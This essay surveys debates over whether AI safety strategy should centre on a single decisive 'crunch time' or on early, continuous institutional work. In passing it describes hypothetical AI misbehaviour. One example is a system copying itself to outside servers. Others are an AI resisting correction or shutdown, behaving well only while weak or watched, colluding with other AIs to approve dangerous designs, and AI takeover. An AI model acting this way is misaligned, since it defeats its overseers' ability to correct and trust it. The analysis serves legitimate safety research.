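# Against planning AI safety strategy around a single "crunch time" moment

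## What "crunch time" means in AI safety planning

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on AI systems and work on the companies, laws and working habits behind them. Much of this work is preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Many AI safety researchers worry that AGI will bring existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

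People who want to reduce that risk have to decide when to act as well as how. A researcher can work on the flaws of today's systems or spend the next few years learning skills for dealing with later ones. A foundation can give its money away this year or hold some back. An organisation can press for better practice across the industry now, or build a team ready to respond when a company is about to switch on something dangerous. The right choice depends a good deal on whether the important decisions will come in a rush. "Crunch time" is the field's informal name for a short period in which people make an unusually large share of the important decisions about AI that can still be influenced. Some people go further and plan as if that period will settle the outcome, so they value earlier work mainly as preparation for it. A more neutral name for a period that settles the outcome is "decisive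 period".

People often expect a decisive period because they think AI development could have a discontinuity, a jump in capability so large or fast that methods tested before it may fail after it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long before passing it. A war or a hurried round of lawmaking could also force many decisions into a short period, even without a technical surprise.

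### How the phrase narrowed

The phrase "crunch time" goes back in discussions of AI risk at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI. In December 2009 he filmed answers to questions from readers of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and the videos came out the following month. According to the *Transcription of Eliezer's January 2010 video Q&A*, one reader asked whether the only legitimate occupations left for an intelligent person were working on advanced AI directly and earning as much as possible to fund those who did. The reader also asked about Michelangelo, Beethoven and science fiction.

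Yudkowsky answered yes, with qualifications. "This is crunch time for the entire human species," he said, comparing the present to the hour before a final exam. He meant crunch time only relative to all of human history. The "hour" might last a decade or thirty years, and most people could not feel the urgency for more than an hour at a stretch. In this first use, "crunch time" was a reason to start at once. Civilisation was spending far too little on existential risks, he thought, so an extra person did more good there than in the arts. He also thought that billions of dollars arriving as part of a fad would be wasted, since few people can work well on a problem when they can't quickly tell that they are wrong.

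Eli Tyre gave the words a much narrower meaning in *How do we prepare for final crunch time?* (2021). He called the last few months to few years before the deadline "final crunch time", and kept plain "crunch time" for the whole century. Tyre had often heard people claim that most of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, would take place in the last few years. He took this as a premise, without trying to prove it, and wrote that if it was true, the main job in 2021 was to equip whoever would be working in those last years.

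Tyre expected the late work to be different in kind because researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on. In 2021 they had none, so much of their work was abstract. Near the end they would have systems built along the same lines as the ones they most needed to align, and capable enough to go wrong in new ways. They could try things, watch them fail and build theory afterwards. Only people with access could do this, so the first item on his list was for alignment researchers to be at the cutting edge of AI, in positions where developers would adopt their work. He also suggested learning the relevant subjects beforehand, getting quick at picking up new AI research tools (which he thought might appear monthly or faster), and rehearsing by working without regard to cost for a week or a month each year.

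Tyre's reader still has plenty to do today, but the premise changes how to value that work. A year of research counts mostly for how much more useful it makes the researcher later, and a result that helps only with current systems counts for little.

One commenter raised a question that Tyre's post had not addressed, asking who would decide that crunch time had begun and on what evidence. The commenter warned that without an agreement made beforehand, people could waste much of the available time arguing about whether to start. Another described an idea for "fire drills", in which a team would spend a day or a week pretending that a laboratory had just announced a breakthrough.

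Tyre came to regret the name. He had meant it as a variation on Yudkowsky's remark, but people who remembered the post tended to drop the word "final" and lose the older idea that the exam was already close and everyone should be studying. When readers nominated the post for a collection of the forum's best essays, he considered retitling it around "the AI endgame". He was not quite happy with that either, because "endgame" suggests the last moves of a grand strategy, but he had in mind people scrambling to understand what was going on and put together something passable.

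Crunch time is also used, in a short post in the series *Slowing AI*, to mean the period shortly before developers deploy "critical models", the systems that determine the outcome. People often claim that time is more valuable then. The post is a starting point for checking this claim, with questions about what extra time would be good for, what is different near the end, and how buying time now trades off against buying it later.

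The differences matter because the same slogan can support opposite plans. Someone who understands "crunch time is what counts" in Yudkowsky's sense should change jobs this month. In Tyre's sense, the same person might do better to spend three years getting into a leading laboratory. A campaigner who takes "crunch time" to mean the weeks before a critical deployment might save political goodwill for a single request to delay it.

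### Decisions spread over time

In *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (January 2023), Rose Hadshar cleared up much of this by starting with decisions instead of the term itself. She considers all the decisions that affect how "transformative AI" turns out, a term that overlaps heavily with AGI but refers to the size of AI's effect on the world. Each decision has an importance, which is how much it changes the outcome, and an influenceability, which is how easily a given person can affect it. People should care more about a decision as either of these increases. They can then place the decisions on a timeline and see where the important and influenceable ones fall.

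Hadshar gives no formula, but multiplying the two quantities makes the idea easier to handle:

weight of a decision = importance × influenceability

Suppose a head of state's choice has an importance of 100, and a small foundation can shift it by one part in a thousand, which gives a weight of 0.1. A university's choice about what to teach its machine learning students has an importance of only 5, but the foundation can shift it by one part in ten, which gives a weight of 0.5. The foundation should therefore give the university's choice five times as much attention. On this view, crunch time is a period when the weights of decisions add up to a lot, and a dramatic event that nobody can influence adds nothing to that total.

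Past decisions have an influenceability of zero, however important they were. Some future ones probably do too, though it may be hard to tell which. Influence also varies from person to person, because people have different contacts and resources, so no single picture of crunch time applies to everybody. Hadshar doubts that the pictures differ wildly between individuals, but thinks they might differ a fair amount between, say, people in government and people in AI laboratories. The term may therefore work better within one field, as in "crunch time for people working on AI policy in Washington".

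A commenter on Hadshar's post supplied the examples she had left out. They include OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the choice of a training objective, the publication of a model's parameters, the passing of a law, and the decision to shut down a system that misbehaved. Another is the decision to write an emergency plan, which people make long before the emergency and which may largely determine what they can do during it.

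The decisions could be spread along the line in several ways, and nobody knows which is right.

Important decisions may cluster around a single peak, so that they are rare for years, then frequent, then rare again. Most discussion of crunch time assumes this pattern. It is also the pattern under which holding effort back makes the most sense, provided the people doing so can recognise the peak and still act when it comes.

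There may instead be several crunch times, perhaps a burst of lawmaking and then, after a quiet stretch, a dangerous deployment. An organisation that uses all its resources on the first will have none left for the next. But it could learn from the first, which would not help if there were only one.

The weights may also decline gradually. Hadshar imagines humanity losing its power bit by bit, so that each year's decisions matter a little less than the last year's. In that world, no event would signal that it was time to act, and effort saved for later would achieve less.

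The peak may also have passed. If the choices that mattered most were early ones about which kinds of AI to build, a group still preparing for the peak has missed it and should do what it can with the smaller decisions that remain.

Any of these curves might end abruptly. Hadshar notes that this could happen because AI systems have taken over and human decisions no longer matter. Such an ending doesn't require a sudden jump in capabilities, since people might hand over control through a long series of small steps. Capabilities might also jump while people still have plenty of choices.

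### A day or five years

Even someone sure that there will be a single crunch time would need to know how long it will last. Hadshar says that a crunch time of one day seems very different from one of five years.

Suppose a company discovers on Monday that its newest system has copied itself to outside servers, and it has until Tuesday to decide whether to turn everything off. Nobody can recruit a team, run a month-long experiment, or get a bill through a legislature by Tuesday. Only things that already exist can help, such as a shutdown procedure that staff have practised, a test whose results they trust, and someone with the authority to give the order. A foundation's reserves would hardly matter, because there would be nothing to buy. Nearly all the useful work for a one-day peak happens beforehand.

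In five years, a student can complete most of a doctorate. Research groups can try a method, find that it fails and try another. Governments can pass laws and amend them. Organizations can use money held in reserve to hire new staff, who will have time to become good at the job. Preparation still helps, but much less depends on having guessed correctly beforehand, and a plan to keep a few people on call would waste most of the opportunity.

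How long crunch time lasts also matters for how people live. Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) responds to people who told her they had put parts of their normal lives on hold because AI risk was an emergency. Her first principle is that the time-scale of the emergency matters. A person can go without sleep for a day, but the same behaviour would be a mistake over the months or years of Tyre's final crunch time. Tyre also says this. He treats rest as one of the inputs to good research and wants people to find out in advance how much they need.

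How many people make the key decisions is a separate question from how long crunch time lasts. Hadshar contrasts a period in which one actor makes one decision with a period in which many thousands of actors make many thousands of decisions. With one actor, nearly everything depends on reaching that actor, but with thousands, no adviser could be present for every decision, and widely shared rules and habits would help more.

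Hadshar values the concept of crunch time partly because it can signal when to switch from improving one's position to acting directly. It can also sum up a lot of information in two words and help many people act together. But the signal is only useful if people can tell that crunch time has arrived. Hadshar compares a world where someone's probability that crunch time is happening now jumps from 5% to 65% with one where it hovers at 48% indefinitely. In the second world, the person never gets a clear signal to switch, whatever the true distribution of decisions. She thinks this could well happen, because the crucial facts may be private to one laboratory, incentives distort what people believe, and nobody has settled what the signs would be. When she wrote, she had seen no work on concrete signs.

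Hadshar wants people to remember that crunch time may never come and could take many forms, but she does not conclude that they should give up the term. She also points out that some preparation is useful on almost any of the curves, such as planning in advance how to respond to a particular high-impact event. That weakens the case for building a whole strategy around one curve, though much of Tyre's advice still applies.

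### The *Pragmatic AI Safety* posts

A fuller argument against relying on a last-minute effort had appeared the year before in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside began publishing in May 2022. Hendrycks was then finishing a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Their approach has three "pillars". One is to work as machine learning researchers do, breaking distant goals into small, measurable problems that many people can attack at once. Another is to minimise "capabilities externalities", meaning that safety research should avoid making AI generally more powerful as a side effect. The third is to treat AI as a sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people, organisations, incentives and rules that build and run it. Hendrycks and Woodside present their approach as a complement to existing ones.

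"Crunch time" is a later description of what Hendrycks and Woodside oppose, and the phrase doesn't appear in their posts. They accept that there may be decisive moments, and they want the field to be ready for the "moments of peril" they expect. They oppose leaving the work until then, because they think safety research has to pass through many stages and stand the test of time. They are equally wary of relying on a single idea. In the fifth post they set out a dozen research areas, from detecting dishonest AI to defending computer networks, and expressly decline to name one as the most important. Hendrycks repeats this view in his 2024 textbook, where the *Conclusion* to the chapter on complex systems says that AI safety is not a mathematical puzzle that can be solved once and for all, and that it will probably need continuing, coordinated effort and strategies that people can adapt as circumstances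 change.

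## How Pragmatic AI Safety argues for early and continuous work

The third and fourth posts of Hendrycks and Woodside's series give most of their reasons for starting early. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) restates many of these reasons as a guide for machine learning researchers. The part of the argument about what causes accidents would, on its own, favour broad work at any date. The case against waiting also requires that some things take a long time to change, or that delay makes them much more expensive to change.

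### Contributing factors and safety culture

Engineers used to explain an accident by tracing a chain of events back to a root cause. For example, a valve sticks, pressure builds and a tank bursts. But perhaps someone skipped the valve's last inspection because the plant was behind schedule, and the operators ignored the alarm because it had often gone off for no reason. Conditions like these, which make an accident more likely without directly causing it, are called contributing factors.

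People often ask how an AI safety project would directly reduce existential risk, and they expect a short story leading from the project to a safe AGI. Hendrycks and Mazeika think this demand excludes too much. There is no such story for giving a company's safety team a bigger computing budget, building a field that rewards researchers for safety results, lowering the cost of safety features, or easing the competition that tempts companies to cut corners. Yet factors like these affect how every system gets built.

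Hendrycks and Woodside compare the factors that affect AI risk to smoking. A doctor can't show that cigarettes caused a particular patient's cancer, but quitting is still good advice. They admit that the comparison fails in one respect, because doctors have data on many smokers, whereas nobody will observe a long series of existential catastrophes or run a randomised trial on preventing them. They therefore look for factors that have mattered repeatedly in other dangerous industries. This is sensible, but it makes the evidence indirect. One commenter on the third post asked why lessons from systems of roughly human intelligence should hold for something more intelligent.

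Another commenter objected that breaking a complicated system into parts often works well, as when epidemiologists model how a disease spreads. The objection is fair, and Hendrycks and Woodside's own lists of factors break the problem into parts. Their narrower point still holds, because a project can be worth funding without a short causal story. They acknowledge that it still needs some causal story, and warn that research only loosely connected to existential risk can drift away from it, especially once people who don't share the original aim take over.

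*Pragmatic AI Safety* puts the most stress on safety culture, the shared attitudes and habits of an organisation or field towards safety. It follows Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents and considers safety culture the most important factor to fix. A US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of System Safety* (Jones, 1987), provides a good illustration. It quotes a 1984 study by the Logistics Management Institute, a research organisation, which praised NASA's policy of "no accidents" and added, "It works." In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart with its crew aboard. Jones attributes the loss partly to a "silent safety program" at NASA that let managers treat critical defects in the booster rockets as acceptable risks. NASA's safety culture explains why it launched the shuttle despite those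 defects.

The story also shows how hard culture is to judge. Informed outsiders had held NASA up as a model less than two years before the accident. Anyone who funds work to improve an AI company's culture will have similar trouble finding out whether it worked.

Work on safety culture has to start early because culture changes slowly. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that many machine learning researchers rolled their eyes at talk of safety and that most of the leading ones were unsympathetic. They expected only a few people to control experiments on the most advanced systems, because those experiments would be so expensive. They doubted that money would win over the leading researchers, many of whom had chosen academic careers over better pay, and expected warnings from people with no technical record to annoy them. They thought interesting, well-defined problems were more likely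 to attract these researchers. Someone has to define such a problem and find a way to measure progress on it. Funders can then pay for prizes and workshops, and after enough researchers have worked on the problem, safety might become an ordinary expectation. A campaign that begins a few months before AGI will not have time for all these steps.

### When factors multiply

Hendrycks and Woodside expect many of the factors to multiply, so that a low value for one drags down the rest. Suppose a good outcome needs four things. A safety method has to work, it has to be affordable, the leading company has to use it, and no rival may release a dangerous system first. Give the first three a probability of 0.9 each and the last 0.1, and treat them as independent:

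0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.073

Raising the weakest factor from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the result to 0.146, while raising one of the strong factors from 0.9 to 1.0 gives only 0.081. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, improving any of them by 0.1 would raise the result by the same amount. A field full of people perfecting the technical method could therefore be working on the wrong thing, even if the method is essential.

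The calculation leaves out how hard each improvement is. Getting rival companies or countries to hold back may be a hundred times harder than improving a method that already works fairly well. The calculation also doesn't depend on when the work is done, so if the weak factor were quick to fix, people could leave it until last.

Multiplication can also favour a single bet. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the equation

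risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

and note that the multiplication sign only means that the three interact. A chemical plant can use less dangerous chemicals, move away from the town, or give its workers protective clothing. Here smaller numbers are better, and bringing any one of them close to zero removes nearly all the risk. A plant that no longer has the chemical doesn't need the clothing. Someone who believes they can eliminate the hazard from AI altogether could use this equation to defend putting everything into that. The four-part sum applies where every condition has to hold, and the risk equation where one strong barrier is enough. Hendrycks and Woodside think AI safety is mostly like the first, which is plausible as long as nobody has a barrier they can trust completely.

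### Early choices and the 75% figure

In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside report that about 75% of the most critical decisions for a system's safety come early in its development. Hendrycks and Mazeika repeat the figure in a later guide, calling it an estimate that combines findings from several technologies. Both texts cite a 1984 report on safety in buying military aircraft, which F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense. Neither explains how the decisions were counted or where "early" ends.

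The number varies between citations. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) gives 70–80% in its text, as an estimate from the defence community, and 80% in a diagram that credits Frola and Miller. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70–90%, but it counts writing requirements and designing the overall architecture as early, while Fleming and Leveson's range covers only the early concept stages.

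The study that praised NASA's policy is almost certainly Frola and Miller's, since *Mission Aware Cyber-physical Security* (2017) lists the Logistics Management Institute as their publisher. In the passages that Jones quotes and summarises, the case for safety work rests on costs and examples. A safety programme for a major aircraft cost about $5 million to $10 million over ten years, and one F-18 fighter cost $25 million, so preventing a single crash would pay for the programme. On the B-52 bomber, a safety engineer noticed that if a cruise missile's front fastenings released and its rear ones did not, parts of the mounting would tear away and badly damage the wing, and the designers changed the design. But nobody formally logged such successes and failures, so it is hard to see how anyone could have calculated what share of all safety decisions came early. The 75% figure looks like the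 judgement of experienced engineers, which deserves some weight, though less than a measurement.

*Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development* tests a related rule of thumb, though it measures effects on a programme's cost rather than on safety. Decisions made before the design freeze, when engineers stop changing the design, accounted for 86% of expected cost, while those made before the earlier concept freeze accounted for only 34%. How much "early" decisions matter therefore depends on which decisions count as early. Engineers also revised more than half of the decisions from the concept phase, but a defect they discovered late took over ten times as much rework.

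It is less clear what counts as the "system" in AI than in aircraft. An air force settles on a design and buys the same aircraft for years, whereas an AI company can change its data, training methods and safeguards with each new model. If the system is the particular model that becomes AGI, its early development might begin only a year before release, and the 75% figure would fit Tyre's plan to have well-prepared people in the right laboratories near the end. The figure supports work many years ahead only if early decisions carry over from one generation of models to the next. Some probably do, such as which tests a company trusts and who has the authority to stop a launch. Even a correct count of decisions would not measure their weight in Hadshar's sense, which is importance times influenceability.

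The Internet is a better example of choices that last. Its designers built an academic tool without security in mind, and after decades of patches its defences are still incomplete and increasingly complicated. Early protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, are hard to replace because so many machines depend on them. Much of AI development doesn't have this problem, because a company can drop a training method without asking its competitors. Industry standards and laws are more like protocols, so getting them right early would matter more. The Internet also remained useful while engineers repaired it, but people who think humanity gets only one chance with AGI don't expect to be able to make such repairs.

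Hendrycks and Woodside give a stronger reason for starting early, which doesn't depend on the 75%. Research takes many steps, and each depends on the one before. Somebody has to notice a problem, define it and work out how to measure it before anyone can compare solutions, and the first solutions usually need replacing. Adding people at the end does little to speed this up. Errors can also survive expert checking. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Another mathematician found the flaw in his proof eleven years later. Proof-checking software would catch Kempe's mistake much sooner today, and better research tools may shorten other steps too, but they can't fully replace years of watching how a safety method fails in ordinary use.

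### What delay costs

Hendrycks and Woodside also think that the work needed to fix a problem grows disproportionately the longer it is neglected, so it is better to work on it often than to let it build up. Whether they are right depends on how that work grows with delay. The numbers below compare leaving a problem alone for ten years with attending to it every year.

| Cost of a gap grows with | One ten-year gap | Ten one-year gaps |
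|---|---|---|
| The square of its length | 100 | 10 |
| Its length | 10 | 10 |
| The square root of its length | 3.2 | 10 |

Waiting takes ten times as many resources with the square but only about a third as many with the square root, in which case the better plan is to leave the problem until the end. Hendrycks and Woodside say that the resources needed "often" rise in the steeper way, but they do not measure this increase for any problem in AI safety.

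The tenfold rework for late defects is some evidence for a steep curve, at least once a design exists. But Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledge that experimental work on alignment would have been of little use before deep learning, the training of large neural networks that now dominates AI, and that many approaches lost favour when large language models arrived. A funder who had paid for that work every year would have paid for much that nobody needed. The curve probably differs between problems. A method tied to one kind of model may be easier to develop once that model exists, while a hostile research culture or a bad law gets harder to change as more people depend on it.

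Hendrycks's 2024 textbook calls for ongoing effort. That effort would be needed even if each year of neglect did the same amount of harm, because people would still have to keep adapting.

### Ideas ready for a crisis

Hendrycks and Woodside expect crises, and they think people are likely to make the worst decisions about AI during them. People take more risks when tensions are high or progress is very fast. The Second World War produced nuclear weapons, and the Cold War made them far more destructive. A war or an arms race could similarly push governments towards AI weapons or power-seeking AI systems. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore want better forecasting and less international conflict, so that there are fewer crises.

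Pragmatic AI Safety also treats a crisis as an opportunity. The economist Milton Friedman wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of COVID-19, when companies could produce an mRNA vaccine within a year because scientists had been working on the technology for decades. If an accident suddenly convinced governments that AI was dangerous, officials would want something they could put into a regulation that month. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that anomaly detection, which alerts people when a system meets or does something unusual, might by then be simple and reliable enough to require by law. Researchers had begun developing it for deep learning several years earlier. A method invented during the crisis would have no track record, so officials could not tell whether it worked.

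A decisive moment is therefore a reason to start work early. Someone who is certain that one month in 2035 will decide the outcome should want the methods to be tested by 2034. Tyre focuses mainly on preparing people, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside want the methods themselves to be old and familiar by then.

Friedman's remark applies to bad ideas too, which makes it less reassuring. A government frightened by a rival's progress might find a plan for a crash weapons programme alongside a plan for safety tests. Which one it picks depends partly on who is present and whom the officials already trust. Publishing methods is therefore not enough, and some people need to spend the years before a crisis getting to know the officials who would use them.

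### Competition

A commenter on the third post asked how safety culture could survive in a field where Google competes with Facebook and China with the United States. If one company spends more on safety, another can get ahead by spending its money on making its systems more capable. The commenter wanted to know which incentives would prevent this and who would enforce them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika treat reducing the drawbacks of safety features as a goal in its own right, because a company has much less reason to refuse a safeguard that slows it by 1% than one that slows it by 20%. They also reject the argument that a well-meaning company should race to reach advanced AI first. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

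That doesn't answer the question about enforcement, and military experience suggests it is a serious one. Since 1969, the US Department of Defense has required safety programmes for the systems it buys, and as the customer it could write that requirement into contracts. Even so, Jones quotes a 1986 complaint from the Naval Safety Center that the Navy was starting safety programmes too late, leaving safety requirements out of many purchases, and failing to correct known hazards. According to the 1984 study, this happens because managers feel pressure over schedule, performance and cost immediately, while the benefits of safety come years later and consist of accidents that don't happen. The study concluded that senior people outside a project had to insist on safety.

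AI companies have no single customer with that kind of power. If competition is as strong as the commenter fears, improving one company's culture will achieve little by itself, and it would be better to work on rules and expectations that bind all the companies. Those take years to establish, so the objection bears more on which early work to do than on whether to start early.

### How early influence could backfire

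Work on the whole field can also do harm throughout it. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss how safety research can make AI more powerful as a side effect. For example, researchers may train a model on people's preferences, hoping to teach it human values. But people prefer cleverer models, so the training can mostly make the model cleverer. Work on truthfulness has a similar problem, because one way to make a model say more true things is to make it know more.

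Such effects can look like progress on safety. In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, models that classified the photographs more accurately also tended to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report a safer system after improving only its accuracy. But Hendrycks and Woodside calculate that even perfect accuracy would give an anomaly-detection score of only about 88%, where guessing scores 50%, so reaching 100% would take work on safety specifically. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both safety and general ability, and to show that safety improved by more than general ability alone would explain.

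Other ways safety work could backfire are harder to measure. Companies are more willing to release a system that people regard as safe, so safety research could bring dangerous systems into use sooner. Hendrycks and Woodside say this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, but they do not estimate its size. Public warnings may attract investors as well as regulators, and warnings that sound hysterical may turn researchers against safety. Hendrycks and Woodside reply, correctly, that someone who took every such worry seriously could never discuss the risk, but this does not settle which warnings do more good than harm.

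The worry is greater for early work. Its appeal is that ideas and habits can spread from one group of researchers to the next, but if they do, mistaken ones spread too, and have longer to do so. Researchers can test a benchmark against general ability before anyone adopts it, but nobody has a comparable test for a fellowship that trains a hundred students in AI safety, thirty of whom then take jobs making models more powerful. Its funders have to track where the students go and be willing to stop paying if too many take such jobs.

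## The case for planning around one decisive period, and the replies

Early safety work stays useful only if its lessons still hold for much more capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained his doubts about this in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. His colleagues restated the case in *The Problem* (2025). They are most worried about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war. They expect it soon after AI reaches human level and think people have to act before it arrives.

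### From fast progress to a single try

The argument starts with how quickly AI can improve. In the board game Go, AI programs went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of Go and, without seeing any human games, became far better than any person in three days. In *The Problem*, MIRI gives several reasons to expect general ability to rise quickly too. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Companies can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting more chips, and better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. MIRI accepts that the need to run experiments would slow down a fast-thinking AI, but the argument holds as long as AI crosses the dangerous range faster than people can respond.

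Developers have to train and test an AI while it is too weak to do serious harm, and then rely on its good behaviour lasting as it gets stronger. Yudkowsky thinks it may not last. A weak system never gets a real chance to take control, so its developers can't observe what it would do with one. MIRI compares this to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to check whether they would abuse real power.

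Developers could deliberately provoke the later problems in weaker systems. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only if they foresaw all the lethal problems, reproduced them in the right form and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system. He also expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time after a sharp rise in ability. His example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of human history their desires served that end well enough. Then, within a period that was very short by evolution's standards, they invented contraception. The example shows that such a break can happen, but not how likely it is, because it is only one case and developers train neural networks far more deliberately than evolution shaped brains.

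Engineers usually learn from failures. Yudkowsky thinks ordinary science would solve alignment if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But if the first failure at a dangerous level of ability kills everyone, there are no retries, and he believes most of the danger comes from this. A failure that doesn't kill everyone might still be hard to reverse, because an AI pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to stop people from changing that goal or switching it off.

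If all this is right, the value of earlier work depends almost entirely on whether it prepares people for that first critical try or prevents the try from happening. In 2022 Yudkowsky saw little hope of preventing it, because the necessary chips were everywhere, researchers kept publishing better algorithms, and he expected that within two years of one actor becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. He therefore thought that whoever built AGI first would have to use it for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he said he did not advocate this. Even so, he doubted that a large increase in the field's funding would help.

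This is planning for a decisive period in its purest form, with one team using one system for one act.

### MIRI's turn to a halt

MIRI began moving from technical research to policy and public communication in mid-2023, and by 2025 it had a different plan. In *The Problem*, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. They called for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence until developers could align it. Their first priority was an "off switch", a way for governments to shut down or ban the most advanced AI projects. Governments would need to know who had the relevant chips, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree beforehand on who could order a shutdown.

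MIRI's Technical Governance Team developed the plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which lists about 400 research questions. The team compares a halt with three alternatives: a US government race for global control of AI, light regulation of private companies, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, medium under the standoff and high under the other two, but treats the difficulty of arranging a halt as a separate drawback. The low rating therefore seems to describe a halt that works, and a funder would have to multiply its benefit by the chance of achieving it.

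Much of the work needed to reach a halt is the gradual influence on institutions that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. Nobody can register the world's AI chips, train inspectors and settle a chain of command in the last month. The governance team wants people to build this capacity before there is the political will to use it, and asks how to win support from different actors and what an emergency plan should contain. The work would also continue after a halt. The team thinks researchers might need decades before anyone could safely resume, and somebody would have to keep the inspections honest and the governments committed throughout.

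MIRI differs from Hendrycks and Woodside over what partial success is worth. Better safety culture at one company does some good even if its rivals ignore the example, but an agreement covering nine-tenths of the world's AI chips might only move the dangerous project to the remaining tenth. MIRI accepts that an off switch can prevent extinction only if it reaches far enough and governments use it soon enough. A campaign for a halt is therefore gradual work whose value depends heavily on one later decision, though an off switch could also help with smaller mishaps, such as AI systems caught in a loop and flooding the internet with traffic.

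### One chance, but many possible odds

Hendrycks and Woodside respond to the argument that safety is all or nothing because humanity has only one chance to get it right. They agree that extinction is all or nothing, but say people can lower its probability step by step. Military and computer security specialists, who also face intelligent opponents, add layers of protection and try to make attacks not worthwhile, rather than looking for a defence that makes failure impossible.

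Hendrycks and Mazeika put numbers on this with "nines of reliability". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In general, if p is the probability of success,

number of nines = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Each extra nine of reliability cuts the probability of failure to a tenth. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 0.1% every year, the expected wait for one is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01% raises the expected wait to 10,000 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that adding nines remains highly valuable, without steeply diminishing returns.

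That conclusion depends on the danger recurring at the same rate every year. If the danger is concentrated in a single decisive period, lowering the risk from 100% to 10% raises the chance of survival by 90 percentage points. Lowering it further to 1% adds 9 points, and to 0.1% adds another 0.9. The first "nine" of safety, a 90% chance of survival, would then matter far more than the later ones, and MIRI thinks the field is very far from reaching it.

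Yudkowsky doesn't treat safety as all or nothing either. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it could carry out the pivotal task. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of total extinction below near certainty, and that getting it under 5% after that would take only slightly more effort. He therefore agrees with Hendrycks and Woodside that the odds can change. But he thinks a great deal of work might hardly change them until someone solves the central problem, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside expect many separate improvements to add up.

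The argument about nines also depends on reliability carrying over to the next system. Suppose that safety work cuts the yearly risk from existing AI from 0.1% to 0.01%, but there is a 20% chance that next year's system breaks every safeguard and causes a catastrophe. The work still does some good, as Hendrycks and Woodside say, but the total risk for that year falls only from 20.08% to 20.01%. Lowering the 20% would require safeguards that survive the jump in capability, a smaller jump, or a way to stop before it. The reply shows that partial progress is worth having, but not that progress on weaker systems survives a discontinuity, which MIRI denies.

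### Reasoning from an unlimited opponent

Hendrycks and Woodside think some of the pessimism comes from what they call asymptotic reasoning, which means taking one quantity to its limit and drawing conclusions from there. For example, a researcher imagines an all-powerful superintelligence, notices that it would defeat any particular safeguard, and concludes that the safeguard is worthless. They consider this a useful exercise but a poor basis for the whole field. Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so researchers who study only that case get little feedback on whether they are making progress. They may also overlook AI that exceeds people in just a few areas. A system that was superhuman only at designing biological weapons could threaten everyone before a superintelligence existed.

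The habit also tends to leave out the defenders. If attackers have extremely capable AI, defenders may have it too, and the gap between them is what matters. Hendrycks and Woodside compare this with law, where taxpayers find loopholes in precise tax rules, but judges can apply looser standards such as "reasonable" or "good faith" to schemes that the rule-makers didn't foresee. AI systems that could apply such standards might similarly police other AI systems.

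Yudkowsky objects to plans that rely on AIs to check one another, arguing that sufficiently intelligent systems could make deals with each other that people could not take part in. For example, an AI might approve another AI's dangerous design in return for a share of the designer's gains. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that collusion is a serious concern and that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others. Their approach therefore depends on preventing any one system from getting far ahead and on making collusion harder. People would have to start on both before a large jump in capabilities, and preventing one system from getting far ahead might be impossible if a single project made the jump alone.

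### A neverending challenge or a few decades

In March 2025, Stephen Casper took the case against a decisive period further in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. Casper was a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working on technical AI governance, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography *Stephen Casper* (2025). He objected to the AI safety community constantly asking "What are your timelines?" because the question implies that humanity will succeed or fail at some critical point. In his view, transformative challenges usually unfold as a series of developments that test people's ability to adapt.

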